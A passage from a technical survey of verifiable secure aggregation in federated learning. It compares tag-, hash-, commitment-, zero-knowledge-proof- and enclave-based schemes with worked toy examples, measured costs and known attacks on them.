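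Zhou also reports that participants compute about seven times faster than in OPSA, a scheme that relies on a protected area of a processor. That comparison is less reliable because the OPSA times come from its own paper and were therefore measured on a different machine. Zhou measured all of its times on a server processor, and a phone would be slower. The times grow in proportion to the size of the update. Checking 80,000 entries took 38 milliseconds, which suggests roughly half a second for a million.

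Protected uploads are the same size as unprotected ones only if the unprotected update also uses eight bytes per entry. Models usually store four bytes per parameter, so a participant would send about twice as much with protection.

The main question about the design is whether the two servers will collude. Zhou suggests using different cloud providers or servers in different countries, and expects conflicting interests and contracts to prevent collusion. But if a phone company hires both operators itself, they share a customer, and the conflict of interests largely disappears.

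### A notary that adds up the tags

*LVSA*, by Li, Zhang and Du (2025), gives the second party much less to do. This auxiliary node only adds up the tags and never handles masked updates. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* adapts the idea to hospitals that train a model on recordings of brain activity, and calls the additional party a notary. In each round the notary publishes a random seed, from which everyone derives five key vectors. Each participant sends the notary five unmasked tags for its update. The notary broadcasts the totals, and the participants compare them with the tags of the server's announced sum.

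The server also knows the keys, because the seed is public before it announces the sum. It can therefore forge a sum, like the server that learned k = (7, 30) and announced (39, 5). Five keys give only five equations, and the server can adjust 60,034 entries, so many false sums satisfy all five. The check should catch a software bug or a server that skips work, but not one that deliberately constructs a forgery. The paper acknowledges this and describes the method as a lightweight consistency check. The notary could not simply wait to publish the seed until the server had announced the sum, because participants need the seed to make their tags and would have to come back online.

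The notary must be independent of the server. It receives five equations about each hospital's update that the server does not learn, which the paper acknowledges as a limited leak. The equations reveal little by themselves about an update with 60,034 entries, but the notary could use the tags to confirm an exact guess. The notary also gets the list of participants from the server, so it adds up the wrong tags if the list is wrong. The paper suggests that participants could instead send the notary receipts signed by the server.

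In tests with 10 simulated hospitals and 100 rounds, the notary's check raised each hospital's total computing time for the protocol from 0.9 to 3.3 seconds and lengthened the training run by about 1.4%. Traffic rose from 248 to 491 megabytes. The increase matches the size of the exact sum, which the server has to send to every hospital for the check in addition to the new model. The five tags take only about 40 bytes. Zhou's participants avoid this second download because they compute the new model from the sum themselves.

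### Moving the check to three servers

In all of these schemes, participants have to wait for the result to check it, which phones often cannot do. *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets participants disconnect as soon as they have uploaded their updates and leaves the checking to three servers with different roles.

Each participant computes two tags with two secret keys and appends them to its update before encrypting everything. The servers then add up the tags and updates in one operation. Suppose the second key in the example is (12, 5). The second tags are 61, 53 and 54, which add up to 67 modulo 101, and the sum (9, 12) also gives 67. The forged sum (39, 5), which passed with the first key, gives 89 and fails. A server would need both keys to construct a forgery, and a guess would succeed with probability only 1/p².

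Participants also attach what Gao and colleagues call a heartbeat, a value tied to the context of the upload, presumably to stop a server from submitting an old sum with old tags.

Gao and colleagues formally analyse correctness and security against a malicious server, and report that the checks add only a small overhead. Each participant makes one upload that includes a few additional numbers. However, participants cannot check anything themselves, because the servers verify the sum with each other and a participant who has gone offline has to trust the result. The two keys must also stay hidden from any server that could alter the sum, so the servers must not share what they know. If one company runs all three servers, its customers are no better off than with a single server.

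### A separate key for every participant

A single leak of a shared key breaks the check for everybody, and a result checked with a secret cannot convince anyone outside the group. Digital signatures avoid both problems because checking them takes no secret. Ordinary signatures cannot be added up, but homomorphic authenticators are signatures that can, so the server can combine the participants' signatures on their updates into one signature on the sum.

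Bottoni and colleagues combine such a scheme, which Schabhüser and others designed, with masking in the style of the 2017 protocol. A trusted party generates the public parameters at the start and can then go offline. Each participant creates a key pair and publishes the public key on a bulletin board. In every round, it sends the server its masked update and an authenticator for the unmasked update. The server adds up the updates, combines the authenticators, and returns both results. Anyone can check the sum using the combined authenticator and the public keys of the participants who contributed.

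The check depends on whose updates are counted, so it is harder to leave someone out. If the server counts only participants 1 and 2, the authenticator is valid for their two keys but not for all three, so the server cannot convince participant 3 that the sum includes its update. In the scheme with a shared k, the sum (7, 6) and the total 27 pass participant 3's check as well as the others'.

Separate keys do not protect the sum if a participant colludes with the server, though. A participant that gives the server its private key lets the server sign any vector in that participant's name. After seeing the true sum, the server can add an update that moves the total to the value it wants, even though the honest participants' contributions are still included.

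A participant took an average of 2.8 seconds to make the authenticators for a million parameters on a machine with 32 virtual processors. The server combined the authenticators of 1,000 participants in about 15 milliseconds, and a participant checked the result in about 10 milliseconds. Each authenticator is 0.28 kilobytes, however many parameters it covers. The tests used ten per update, which adds less than three kilobytes to each upload.

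Updates have to be scaled and rounded to whole numbers before signing. When four decimal places were kept, the models were as accurate as without the protocol. With two, the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 79% to 10%. The protocol does not yet handle clients that drop out, although Bottoni and colleagues say they could extend it to do so.

They take their security proofs from the two schemes they combine. One proof shows that masked updates stay hidden, and the other that nobody can forge an authenticator or learn the individual inputs from a combined one. Neither proof covers the combination, in which the server sees each participant's authenticator before adding them up. Since anyone can check an authenticator with the public key, the server can apparently test guesses about a single update and learn whether a guess is exactly right.

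With 100,000 parameters per authenticator, the server could not try every possibility, but it could reliably tell two candidates apart. Short vectors would be much more dangerous. Bottoni and colleagues suggest splitting the update into more pieces so that several processor cores can work in parallel. In the extreme case, if an authenticator covered a single parameter between −1 and 1 with four decimal places, the server would need to try only 20,001 values. Participants could prevent this guessing by masking the authenticators too, as Zhou's participants do with their tags.

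### Noticing an omission

Even a participant that knows the server left out its update may be unable to do anything about it. Others cannot tell the omission from a genuine dropout, because the update is missing in both cases.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, try to detect omitted updates without tags, by testing the averaged model. In each round one participant secretly acts as the verifier. It trains normally but also adds a harmless backdoor to its copy of the model, for example by training it to classify any dog picture with a small red square as a bird. It strengthens this part of its update so that the backdoor survives averaging. When the new model arrives, the verifier tests it on dog pictures with the square. If the model does not classify them as birds, the server probably left out the verifier's update. Later training soon erases the backdoor.

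The server must not know whose turn it is to verify, or it could include the verifier and leave out others. Participants therefore receive secret numbers at the start that determine when each of them verifies. With 20 hospitals, each gets a turn every 20 rounds. A server that drops one hospital in a single round has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the verifier. If it drops the same hospital 20 rounds in a row, one of those rounds will be that hospital's turn. Qin and colleagues report a detection probability of 99.99% over 100 rounds with omissions. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, their method was more than 1,000 times as fast as cryptographic checks, and it needs neither a second server nor additional messages.

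This is much weaker evidence than a tag. A server that includes every update and then adds a small change will probably leave the red-square response intact, whereas any such change alters the tag of the sum. The method also conflicts with limits on the size of updates, which are the best defence against a participant that works for the server. The verifier has to enlarge part of its update for its effect to show in the aggregate, and a filter that looks for backdoors may well reject it.

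## Checking the sum with homomorphic hashes and commitments

A linear tag protects the sum only while the server does not know the key, and any participant can leak the key. A homomorphic hash can avoid this problem because everyone, including the server, may know how to compute it. Like a tag, it compresses an update into one short value, and the hashes of several updates combine into the hash of their sum. A hash is slower to compute, because it needs an exponentiation for each entry of the update where a tag needs only a multiplication.

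### Hashes that multiply

The simplest homomorphic hash is H(x) = g^x, where g is a fixed public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Multiplying two powers of g adds their exponents:

H(a) · H(b) = g^a · g^b = g^(a+b) = H(a + b)

In a toy version with modulus 47 and g = 3, suppose the three participants hold 5, 9 and 4 again. Their hashes are 3⁵, 3⁹ and 3⁴, which are 8, 37 and 34 modulo 47, and the product of the hashes is 6. If the server announces the sum 18, each participant computes 3¹⁸, also gets 6 and accepts. If the server announces 25, they get 9 and reject it. (The powers of 3 modulo 47 repeat after 23 steps, so 41 would pass too. In real schemes they repeat only after about 2²⁵⁶ steps.)

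An update with d entries needs d public numbers, called bases, one for each entry:

H(x) = g₁^x₁ · g₂^x₂ · … · g_d^x_d

The hash is a single number, however long the update is. To get a false sum accepted, the server would have to find a different vector with the same hash as the true sum. Doing so is as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem, which here means finding the exponent that turns one base into another.

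The server must not choose the bases. If it picked g₁ = 3 and g₂ = 3⁵ = 8, it could raise the first entry of the sum by 5 and lower the second by 1 without changing the hash. Participants can prevent this by deriving the bases from a public text. A colluding participant then has no secret that would help the server forge a sum. The participants only have to sign their hashes so the server cannot replace them in transit.

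### Guessing what a hash hides

Nobody can feasibly work out x from g^x if x is a random 256-bit number, but the entries of an update are much smaller. A 16-bit entry has only 65,536 possible values. The server can compute g⁰, g¹, g² and so on, with one multiplication per step, and store the results in a table in less than a second on an ordinary computer. If participants publish a hash of each entry, the server can use the table to look up every entry of every update in every round. In the toy version, it can look up participant 2's hash, 37, and find that the update is 9, because 3⁹ = 37.

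Hashing the whole vector into one value makes the search harder, since even two entries allow 4.3 billion combinations. But the hash, like an unmasked tag, can still be used to confirm a correct guess. Anyone can test a guess against a public hash, while testing one against a linear tag requires the key.

The data that participants send for verification can expose many of their updates. Hahn and colleagues, who designed VerSA, attacked the verification mechanism of an earlier scheme and recovered 98% of the encrypted local models within 21 hours. Because the attack took hours and missed a few models, it looks more like guessing than a break of the encryption, which would probably have exposed all the models or none. The server does not need to remove any masks in such an attack, because the participants have also sent it verification data derived from the same updates.

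### Blinding the hash

Participants can stop the guessing by adding a random number to the exponent. A Pedersen commitment uses a second base h and fresh randomness r:

C = g^x · h^r

In the toy version, let h = 2.

| Participant | Update x | Randomness r | Commitment 3^x · 2^r modulo 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 37 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 42 |
| Combined | 18 | 20 | 36 |

Participant 1's commitment is 37, which was also the plain hash of 9. Every possible update fits this commitment with some value of r, so a table of powers does not reveal the update.

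To check the sum 18, the participants now also need the total of the random numbers, 20, so that they can compute 3¹⁸ · 2²⁰ = 36. If they published their individual random numbers, the server could divide 37 by 2⁷, get the plain hash 8 and resume guessing. Secure aggregation therefore has to add up the random numbers too, for instance as one more masked number beside the update. Both totals must cover exactly the same participants. If a participant is missing from only one total, a correct sum fails the check, as happened in the protocol that Zarinjouei repaired.

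The server may supply the total of the random numbers itself. To announce 25 as the sum, it would need a false total that matches. In the toy version 2 works, since 3²⁵ · 2² = 36. In a group of realistic size, finding such a number means solving the discrete logarithm problem, unless somebody knows which power of g equals h. Here 2 = 3¹⁷, and anyone who knows that can open a commitment to any value, so h also has to come from a public source.

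### VerifyNet

According to Zhou, VerifyNet (Xu and others, 2020) was the first verifiable aggregation scheme. It adds homomorphic hashes to the 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, so participants must stay online for several exchanges per round. Zhou criticises its slow verification and heavy communication. The communication is heavy because the evidence grows with the length of the update. If each four-byte entry came with one 32-byte hash, a million-parameter model would need 32 megabytes of evidence for a 4-megabyte update.

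VerifyNet's hash also depends on a secret key that all participants share. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* reports two attacks, both confirmed by experiment. In one, a server that colludes with participants gets the shared key and forges data. In the other, the server combines evidence from past rounds. Because multiplying the hashes adds the underlying values, the server can turn valid evidence for the sums 18, 14 and 11 into valid evidence for 18 + 14 − 11 = 21, a sum that no group of participants produced.

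The repair randomises how the hash key is generated and encrypts the additional verification data so that the server cannot extract such differences from old rounds. With 500 participants and 5,000 gradient entries each, it requires 0.58% more computation and 3.46% more communication than VerifyNet. Both attacks worked because a secret stayed useful after it should have expired or after one participant had leaked it.

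Liao and colleagues write that mainstream schemes that use homomorphic hashes depend on information that participants hide from the server. VerifyNet does, but a hash with public bases has no such secret.

### VeriFL and its flaw

VeriFL, by Guo, Liu and others (2020), uses one hash for the whole update, so the evidence stays the same size regardless of the model's size. The participants first commit to their hashes and reveal them only after the server has announced its sum. Without this step, a participant colluding with the server could wait for it to announce a false sum of 21 and then publish the hash of 7, so that the product of this hash and the honest hashes of 5 and 9 would match the hash of 21.

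Participants can check a batch of rounds together, for example by multiplying each round's sum by a random number, adding up the results and hashing the total once, instead of hashing every sum separately. This saves a lot of computation, but the participants may train on false models until the end of the batch. If the server has rigged one of those models to expose records, the check comes too late to prevent it. Zhou also notes that the work of checking grows with the number of participants, because each of them has to process everybody's evidence.

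VeriFL did not blind its hashes, and its commitments hid them only until the participants revealed them. After that, an attacker could use an update's hash to guess the update if it had few possible values. In May 2022, Jinhyun So helped VeriFL's designers see that their security proof was wrong. In August, *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) described the flaw and a patch.

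The simulator from the definition of security, the program that has to fake a convincing run from the permitted output alone, shows the flaw. It is given the sum, 18, but not the three updates. It could set each update to 6 and publish the hash 24 three times, which gives the right product. But an attacker who already knows that participant 1 holds either 5 or 7 expects to see 8 or 25, and so can tell the fake from the real run. The real hashes therefore reveal more than the sum.

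Guo's patch has the participants hash their masked updates instead. In the example, exponents wrap around at 23, so the masks do too. (The pair masks cancel as usual, and the table leaves them out.)

| Participant | Update | Personal mask | Masked update modulo 23 | Hash of the masked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 36 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 42 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Combined | 18 | 11 | 6 | 24 |

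1. Each participant commits to the seed of its mask.
2. It sends its masked update to the server, along with the signed hash of the masked update.
3. The server publishes the masked total, 6, and passes on the hashes. The participants can verify that 3⁶ equals the product of the hashes, 24.
4. The participants open their commitments, add up the masks and subtract them from the masked total. That gives 6 − 11 = −5, which is 18 modulo 23.

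The hashes are now of random numbers, so an attacker learns nothing by guessing an update and hashing it. Without the commitments in step 1, an accomplice could lie about its mask after seeing the masked total. If participant 3 claimed a mask of 17 instead of 20, the result would be 21.

Guo proves the patched protocol secure against a malicious server that colludes with fewer than t and fewer than 2t − N participants, where N is the number of participants and t is how many must respond. With N = 100 and t = 67, the server may collude with up to 33 of them, the same number as in the 2017 protocol. Unlike the 2017 theorem, Guo's also covers the correctness of the result.

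The patch makes the masked numbers longer. Because they now appear as exponents, they must use the same modulus as the exponents, which is typically about 256 bits. Participants would send 32 bytes for every entry unless they packed several entries into each number.

Guo also lists attacks that even the patched protocol does not prevent. Participants can still poison the model with false updates, infer other people's data from a correct sum, or submit a huge number that makes the total wrap around the modulus. Range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within set limits, would prevent the last attack, but Guo considers them inefficient.

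### LightVeriFL and the price of exponentiation

Dropouts complicate every scheme in which participants supply hashes. If a phone uploads its update and then disconnects, the sum includes the update, but the hashes needed to check the sum are incomplete. The remaining participants can restore a missing hash from shares, but doing this separately for each missing phone takes a long time if hundreds have left. LightVeriFL (Buyukates, Jinhyun So and colleagues, 2024) recovers the combined hash of all the missing participants in one step. Its hashes and commitments have a fixed length, and participants can check several rounds in one batch.

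Qin and colleagues measured LightVeriFL on three image classifiers in March 2026 to compare it with their own backdoor method. The first column of figures gives each model's usual approximate size, and the others give seconds per round.

| Model | Parameters | Making the evidence | Checking | Combining the evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 36.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 38.6 |
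| MobileNet-V1 | 3.2 million | 492.2 | 10.1 | 15.1 | 517.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 1,809.0 | 71.9 | 53.3 | 1,934.2 |

The extra traffic was only 1.31 kilobytes per round, but making the evidence took about 0.15 milliseconds per parameter. For ResNet-18, that is 32 minutes per round, or more than two days over 100 rounds. This might be acceptable for a hospital, but it would not be for a phone that trains only while idle and charging. Zhou's linear tags would need roughly half a second per million parameters, compared with about 150 seconds for this method.

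These figures probably overstate the gap. Qin and colleagues implemented LightVeriFL themselves and had a competing method to promote. Speed also depends on how well a program uses well-known shortcuts for multiplying many powers together, and on the number of processors. Bottoni and colleagues' authenticators took 2.8 seconds for a million parameters, but on 32 virtual processors, which could amount to as much as 90 seconds of processor time.

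### Helpers who stay online

The schemes so far need participants to come back after they upload their updates, and phones often can't. *Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning* (Behnia, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2023) proposes e-SeaFL, a protocol in which participants upload once per round and two or more assisting nodes stay online instead. Each participant shares a secret seed with every node and derives its masks from these seeds. After the upload, the nodes send the server the totals of the masks. The updates stay hidden as long as at least one node is honest. Participants could take turns as nodes.

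For the check, each participant commits to its update with a variant of the Pedersen commitment that multiplies every entry by a secret number ρ:

C = h^r · g₁^(ρx₁) · … · g_d^(ρx_d)

The number ρ is meant to stop the server from producing valid commitments of its own. But the commitments combine correctly only if all participants use the same ρ, so the scheme again depends on a shared secret. A server that learned ρ from one participant could multiply the combined commitment by g₁^(7ρ) and raise the first entry of the announced sum by 7. To rule this out, participants would have to sign their commitments and check each other's, as they do in the patched VeriFL.

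Behnia and colleagues report that e-SeaFL is about five orders of magnitude faster than MicroFedML for 1,000 participants with 100,000 weights each. MicroFedML does not verify the sum, so the comparison shows how much time the assisting nodes save but not how much time verification adds. The paper also swaps the definitions of "binding" (which means nobody can change the committed number) and "hiding" (which means nobody can read it), but this does not affect the protocol.

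*FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also lets participants send a single message per round. The protocol hides the sum from the server as well, so the server has much less to gain from sending out a manipulated model. In tests it ran up to 1,000 times as fast as the most similar earlier protocols. However, its strict definition of a correct result works only if everybody takes part. Once the protocol tolerates dropouts, nobody can tell whether the server left out an update or never received it, so the guarantee has to be weaker. The same limit applies to the hashes. If the server discards participant 3's update and hash, the remaining hashes, 8 and 37, multiply to 14, which is the correct hash for the sum of the remaining updates.

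### PriVeriFL

*PriVeriFL* (Wang, Polato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the masks with Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. Participants verify the result with a homomorphic hash and signatures, which need no extra exchanges and do not grow with the model. A trusted authority sets up the parameters and issues certificates.

Paillier encryption is slow and makes the data much larger, so Wang and colleagues encrypt only part of each parameter. They ran membership inference and model inversion attacks on different bits of the parameters to estimate how much each bit revealed about the training data. The high bits revealed nothing sensitive in these tests, so participants send them unencrypted. Leaving those bits unencrypted and packing many values into each encryption cut communication to 1.65% of what standard Paillier encryption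 needs, and the computation for encrypting and decrypting to 0.88%.

These tests are weaker evidence for privacy than a simulation proof, because they show only that two kinds of attack failed on the high bits, and a better attack could succeed. In the simulation framework, the server would count as learning something new, because the high bits of one participant's parameters cannot be computed from the sum.

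The first version, PriVeriFL-A, is designed to check the sum even when the server is malicious, but all participants have the same key pair, so a single participant that colludes with the server exposes everybody's updates. PriVeriFL-B splits the decryption key so that t − 1 colluders learn nothing about an honest participant's update, but t participants must then be available to decrypt.

Wang and colleagues rely on a simpler test to deal with colluding participants who submit false updates. Honest participants can watch whether the model improves and quit if it does not. This may catch sabotage, but it probably won't catch a well-made backdoor.

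### Forgeries against verifiable homomorphic encryption

With verifiable homomorphic encryption, a server computes on encrypted data and the data's owner can verify the decrypted result. This could support more complicated ways of combining updates than a sum. Some fast schemes hide test values among the real data. The owner encrypts a few inputs whose correct results it already knows, perhaps along with several copies of the real inputs, and mixes them in a secret order. The owner accepts the result if the test results are right and all the copies agree. A server that does not know the order is very unlikely to change every copy of the real result in the same way without also changing a test result.

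Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, forged results under three such schemes from 2024, two by Chatel and others and one by Albrecht and others. In two of the schemes, the server extracts the secret in encrypted form from its inputs. Without reading the secret, it can compute with it as it does with the data and build a forgery that leaves the test values intact. In the third scheme, which hides its secret differently, the server exploits the structure of the encoding to produce outputs that are right at the test points and wrong elsewhere.

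The designers of one scheme proposed settings for 80-bit security, which means an attacker should need about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Cheon and Jang show that these settings give at most 10 bits, or about 1,000 attempts. Their forgeries against the other two schemes always succeed if the encryption is fully homomorphic, meaning it allows any computation on the encrypted data.

The number of orders a server would have to guess measures security only against guessing, but the malicious server in the schemes' own threat model may run any program on what it receives, including one that uses the encrypted secret without decrypting it. These forgeries do not carry over directly to PriVeriFL or FOVA, because Paillier encryption allows only additions and both schemes verify results in other ways. They matter more for systems that use fully homomorphic encryption to filter or clip updates before adding them,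 because the server can then perform every operation the attack requires.

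## Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware

Tags and hashes can check a sum, but a server often does more than sum updates. It may weight each update by the number of records behind it, reject suspicious updates or add noise, and it can cheat at any of these steps. Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware can cover the whole calculation. A zero-knowledge proof lets the server show that it followed a stated rule without revealing the numbers it used. With attested hardware, the processor signs a statement about which program it ran.

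### A sum as a statement to prove

General proof systems work with arithmetic circuits, which are lists of equations, or constraints, that contain only additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. The prover shows that it knows numbers that satisfy all the constraints. The verifier sees some of these numbers, called the public input, while the rest, called the witness, stay hidden.

In the example of blinded commitments, three participants committed to the updates 5, 9 and 4 with the random numbers 7, 11 and 2, which gave the commitments 37, 12 and 42. To prove that the sum is 18, the server takes the three commitments and the 18 as public input. Its witness consists of the updates and the random numbers. The constraints are:

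1. 3^w₁ · 2^r₁ = 37, 3^w₂ · 2^r₂ = 12 and 3^w₃ · 2^r₃ = 42 (modulo 47)
2. t = w₁ + w₂
3. 18 = t + w₃

Line 1 requires the hidden numbers to match what the participants committed to, so the server cannot swap in other updates. Lines 2 and 3 are the additions, with one constraint for each.

The additions are a small part of the computation. ResNet18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters. With 32 participants, the circuit needs 31 additions per parameter, or roughly 350 million in total. If participants commit to every parameter separately, the circuit must also check about 360 million commitments, each of which takes hundreds of multiplications.

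To verify a weighted average, the circuit multiplies each hospital's change by its record count and adds the results. For the two hospitals in the example, this gives 3,000 × 0.2 − 1,000 × 0.4 = 200. Because the circuit cannot divide directly, it checks that the announced average times the total record count, 4,000, equals 200, which holds for 0.05. The hospitals also have to commit to their record counts, or the server could choose the weights after seeing the updates.

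### zkFL from commitment to verification

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, designed a proof of this kind to catch a server that drops, replaces or invents updates. A round works as follows:

1. Each participant commits to its update and signs the commitments. It sends them to the server along with the update itself and the random numbers.
2. The server adds up the updates and multiplies the commitments. In the example it gets the sum 18 and the combined commitment 36.
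3. It proves that the commitments match the updates it holds, that these add up to the sum, and that the right participant signed each commitment. The sum is part of the witness here, and only its commitment is public.
4. It sends the sum, the combined commitment and the proof to the participants.
5. The participants verify the proof and start training on the new model.

The description has a gap at step 4. A participant that receives 18 and 36 cannot tell whether they match unless it knows the total of the random numbers, 20, which the server does not send. A malicious server could attach a valid proof to a false sum. Sending the 20 would close the gap but make the proof unnecessary, because participants could then multiply the three commitments themselves and check that the product equals 3¹⁸ · 2²⁰, as they do with homomorphic hashes. For a plain sum, a general proof therefore adds little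 except that outsiders can check it without learning the sum. It becomes worthwhile when the server does something that participants cannot check by multiplying commitments, such as filtering. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes zkFL as limited to unweighted sums and proposes a single proof for weighting, dropout recovery, filtering and noise.

The proof also covers only the updates that the server lists. Wang and colleagues argue that dropping an update makes the proof invalid, but this is true only if the update's commitment is still in the public input. If the server leaves out the commitment too, the proof is valid, and the omission looks like a dropout to everyone except the participant who sent the update.

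The server took 54.72 minutes to generate a proof for ResNet50, which has 23.5 million parameters. The 2026 survey by Rizzini and colleagues gives about 15 minutes for ResNet18 and lists 32 participants for both networks. That participant count is somewhat uncertain, because Wang and colleagues relate proving time only to network size, although the server has to check 32 times as many commitments for 32 participants as for one. Before the server could begin proving, each participant needed 10 to 20 minutes to commit to a ResNet18 update.

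Checking took about half as long as proving, which Wang and colleagues regard as practical for participants with modest machines. But checking took 27 minutes per round for ResNet50, which is a lot, especially for a phone. Verifiable computation is supposed to make checking a result take much less computation than producing it, yet a single computer could add up the 32 updates in seconds. The proof is only 628 kilobytes, but the verifier also has to process the public input. According to Rizzini and colleagues, each participant's commitments for ResNet50 take up about 491 megabytes, so 32 participants produce nearly 16 gigabytes.

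In a second version of zkFL, the proof is checked by miners, the computers that maintain a public blockchain. They also record a hash of the combined commitment, so participants only have to look up the hash. This version chooses each round's participants with a verifiable random function, whose output the holder of a secret key can compute and prove correct but cannot choose. Participants have to wait until a blockchain entry is final, which takes about an hour on Bitcoin and 15 minutes on Ethereum. Over 500 rounds, the waiting would total about 21 days on Bitcoin or 5 days on Ethereum.

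### Other proofs, tested under other conditions

Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi's zkFDL uses hashes of the updates, instead of commitments, as public input, so the proof takes less computation to check. A program on the Ethereum blockchain verifies it using 1.4 million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, for 10 participants and 1.8 million for 20. If the hashes contain no randomness, anyone can test guesses about the updates against them, as with unblinded homomorphic hashes.

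Groth16, the proof system behind zkFDL, needs a setup for each circuit that generates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs of false statements, so if the server's operator runs the setup alone, the proof doesn't protect participants from that operator. The participants could instead run the setup jointly, so that forging a proof would require all of them to collude.

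VerifBFL, by Bellachia and others, uses a recursive proof system called Nova to avoid building one huge circuit. The prover shows that one small step is correct and folds the result into the proof of the next. To add 5, 9 and 4, for example, the first step shows that 5 + 9 = 14 and the second that 14 + 4 = 18. The final proof covers both steps, and the time needed to check it doesn't depend on the number of steps. The server took 2.2 seconds to prove an aggregation, and the verifier took 0.5 seconds to check it.

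VerifBFL was tested on a laptop processor with five participants and a small classifier of handwritten digits, while zkFL's networks had millions of parameters. The results therefore don't show that VerifBFL is 400 times as fast as zkFL. Rizzini and colleagues write that a strict comparison is not feasible, because test conditions vary widely and many papers leave out important measurements.

Even small circuits can be slow to prove. In *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a server proves that it weighted every update in the recorded set correctly and applied the average to the previous model. With five participants and images of handwritten digits, producing the proof took 121 seconds on a server with 32 virtual processors, and checking it took 1.4 seconds. An auditor who keeps the round's messages can repeat the check years later without seeing anyone's data. The paper explicitly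 excludes updates that the server never recorded from this guarantee, and suggests a public log of submissions to cover them.

### What a processor signs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrator, cannot read or change. Before a program starts there, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the program's code, configuration and initial state. The processor then signs the measurement with a key that only the hardware holds. The signed statement, called an attestation, also contains a random number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old attestation, and it may include other data, such as a public key.

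A participant checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. It can then encrypt its update with the enclave's public key, so only the measured program can read it. If everything works, the server's operator learns only what the program releases, and the program adds up the updates as written. A single server can thus provide both input privacy and a correct sum without heavy cryptography. However, as NIST points out, everyone has to trust the processor's maker.

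The measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is correct. If a programmer adds a line that raises every total by 7, the processor measures and signs the faulty program as readily as the correct one. Somebody has to read the source code, compile it, and confirm that the result has the signed measurement. They have to repeat this after every software update, because each update changes the measurement. Rizzini and colleagues also note that checking an attestation depends on services and certificates that the manufacturer runs, which makes it harder to audit a training run years later.

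The program's output may also expose participants even though the data inside the enclave stays confidential. An enclave that correctly adds 32 updates will release the target's update if the other 31 are zero, as in the model inconsistency attack. To prevent this, the measured program would have to check that every participant received the same model.

### Signing every step

An attestation made when a program starts does not show which data the program later processed. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024; system previously called VerifiableFL) addresses this by having the processor sign a record after every step of training. Each record contains hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs, and an auditor links records whose hashes match.

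Suppose the server adds up three updates in round 5. The record of the addition lists the hashes of the updates and their sum. The next record must list the same sum as an input and the new model as its output, and each participant's training record in round 6 must start from that model. If the server drops participant 3's update, no later step uses the output of participant 3's training record. If it sends participant 1 a crafted model, the model's hash matches no earlier output. The auditor can detect omission and model inconsistency, but a crafted model exposes participant 1's update before anyone checks. Participants could audit each round before sending the next update, because the check is fast: it took 19 seconds in total for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds.

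Guo and colleagues call their protected areas exclaves. An exclave prevents tampering but, unlike an enclave, does not prevent reading. Its only secret is the signing key, which is stored in a separate security chip, so an operator that reads everything else cannot forge a record. The operator can still read the updates, so participants who want input privacy have to add secure aggregation, as the paper suggests.

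In a test with four participants and the language model GPT-2, adding up the updates took 50 seconds over ten rounds, compared with 9 seconds without protection. The whole training run took 11% longer. Rizzini and colleagues list 5 seconds per round as the overhead of checking the aggregation, but this includes the addition itself, so the extra time is about 4 seconds. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so the server processed about 500 million numbers per round. zkFL needed about 15 minutes to process fewer numbers, 360 million, for ResNet18 with 32 participants.

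The participants in this test also trained inside protected hardware, which hospitals can rent but phone owners generally cannot. No processor yet offers a true exclave, because only AMD could make the necessary firmware changes. Guo and colleagues emulated the security chip in software on the main processor, where an attacker has a better chance of extracting the key.

V-FLEX, by Bouamama and others, puts less inside the protected area. Participants test an encrypted total before decrypting it. The server adds up the total on an ordinary machine, while an enclave holds the keys for the integrity tags and computes and checks the tags. With ten participants and a small classifier, this took the server about 80 milliseconds. An attacker who read the tag key out of the enclave could presumably forge a tag for a false total, as a server can with a leaked key in the linear tag schemes.

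A system by Kalapaaking and others instead uses several blockchain nodes. Each node adds up the updates in its own enclave, and the nodes then agree on the result. Aggregation took 2.7 seconds with 40 participants and VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

### Attacks on enclaves

An enclave shares caches and other parts of the processor with other programs on the same machine, and an attacker can sometimes infer the enclave's secrets from how these shared parts behave. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted the keys that Intel's enclaves used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid signature for the measurement of any program, even one that never ran, so the leak removes the guarantee of correctness as well as privacy.

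An attacker may be able to steal other keys even if the signing key is safe. Guo and colleagues describe an attacker that steals the key for an enclave's encrypted connection. It can then send any message over that connection, and the other side will believe that the message comes from the measured program.

In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, another group extracted attestation keys by attaching equipment that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attackers who can physically tamper with a machine, and Guo and colleagues also exclude advanced physical attacks. Excluding these attacks is reasonable when the attacker breaks in over the internet, but much less so when the attacker is a malicious operator who owns the machine and can open it at any time. Keeping the server in another company's data centre would make tampering harder, since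 the operator would need that company's help.

### Attested aggregation in use

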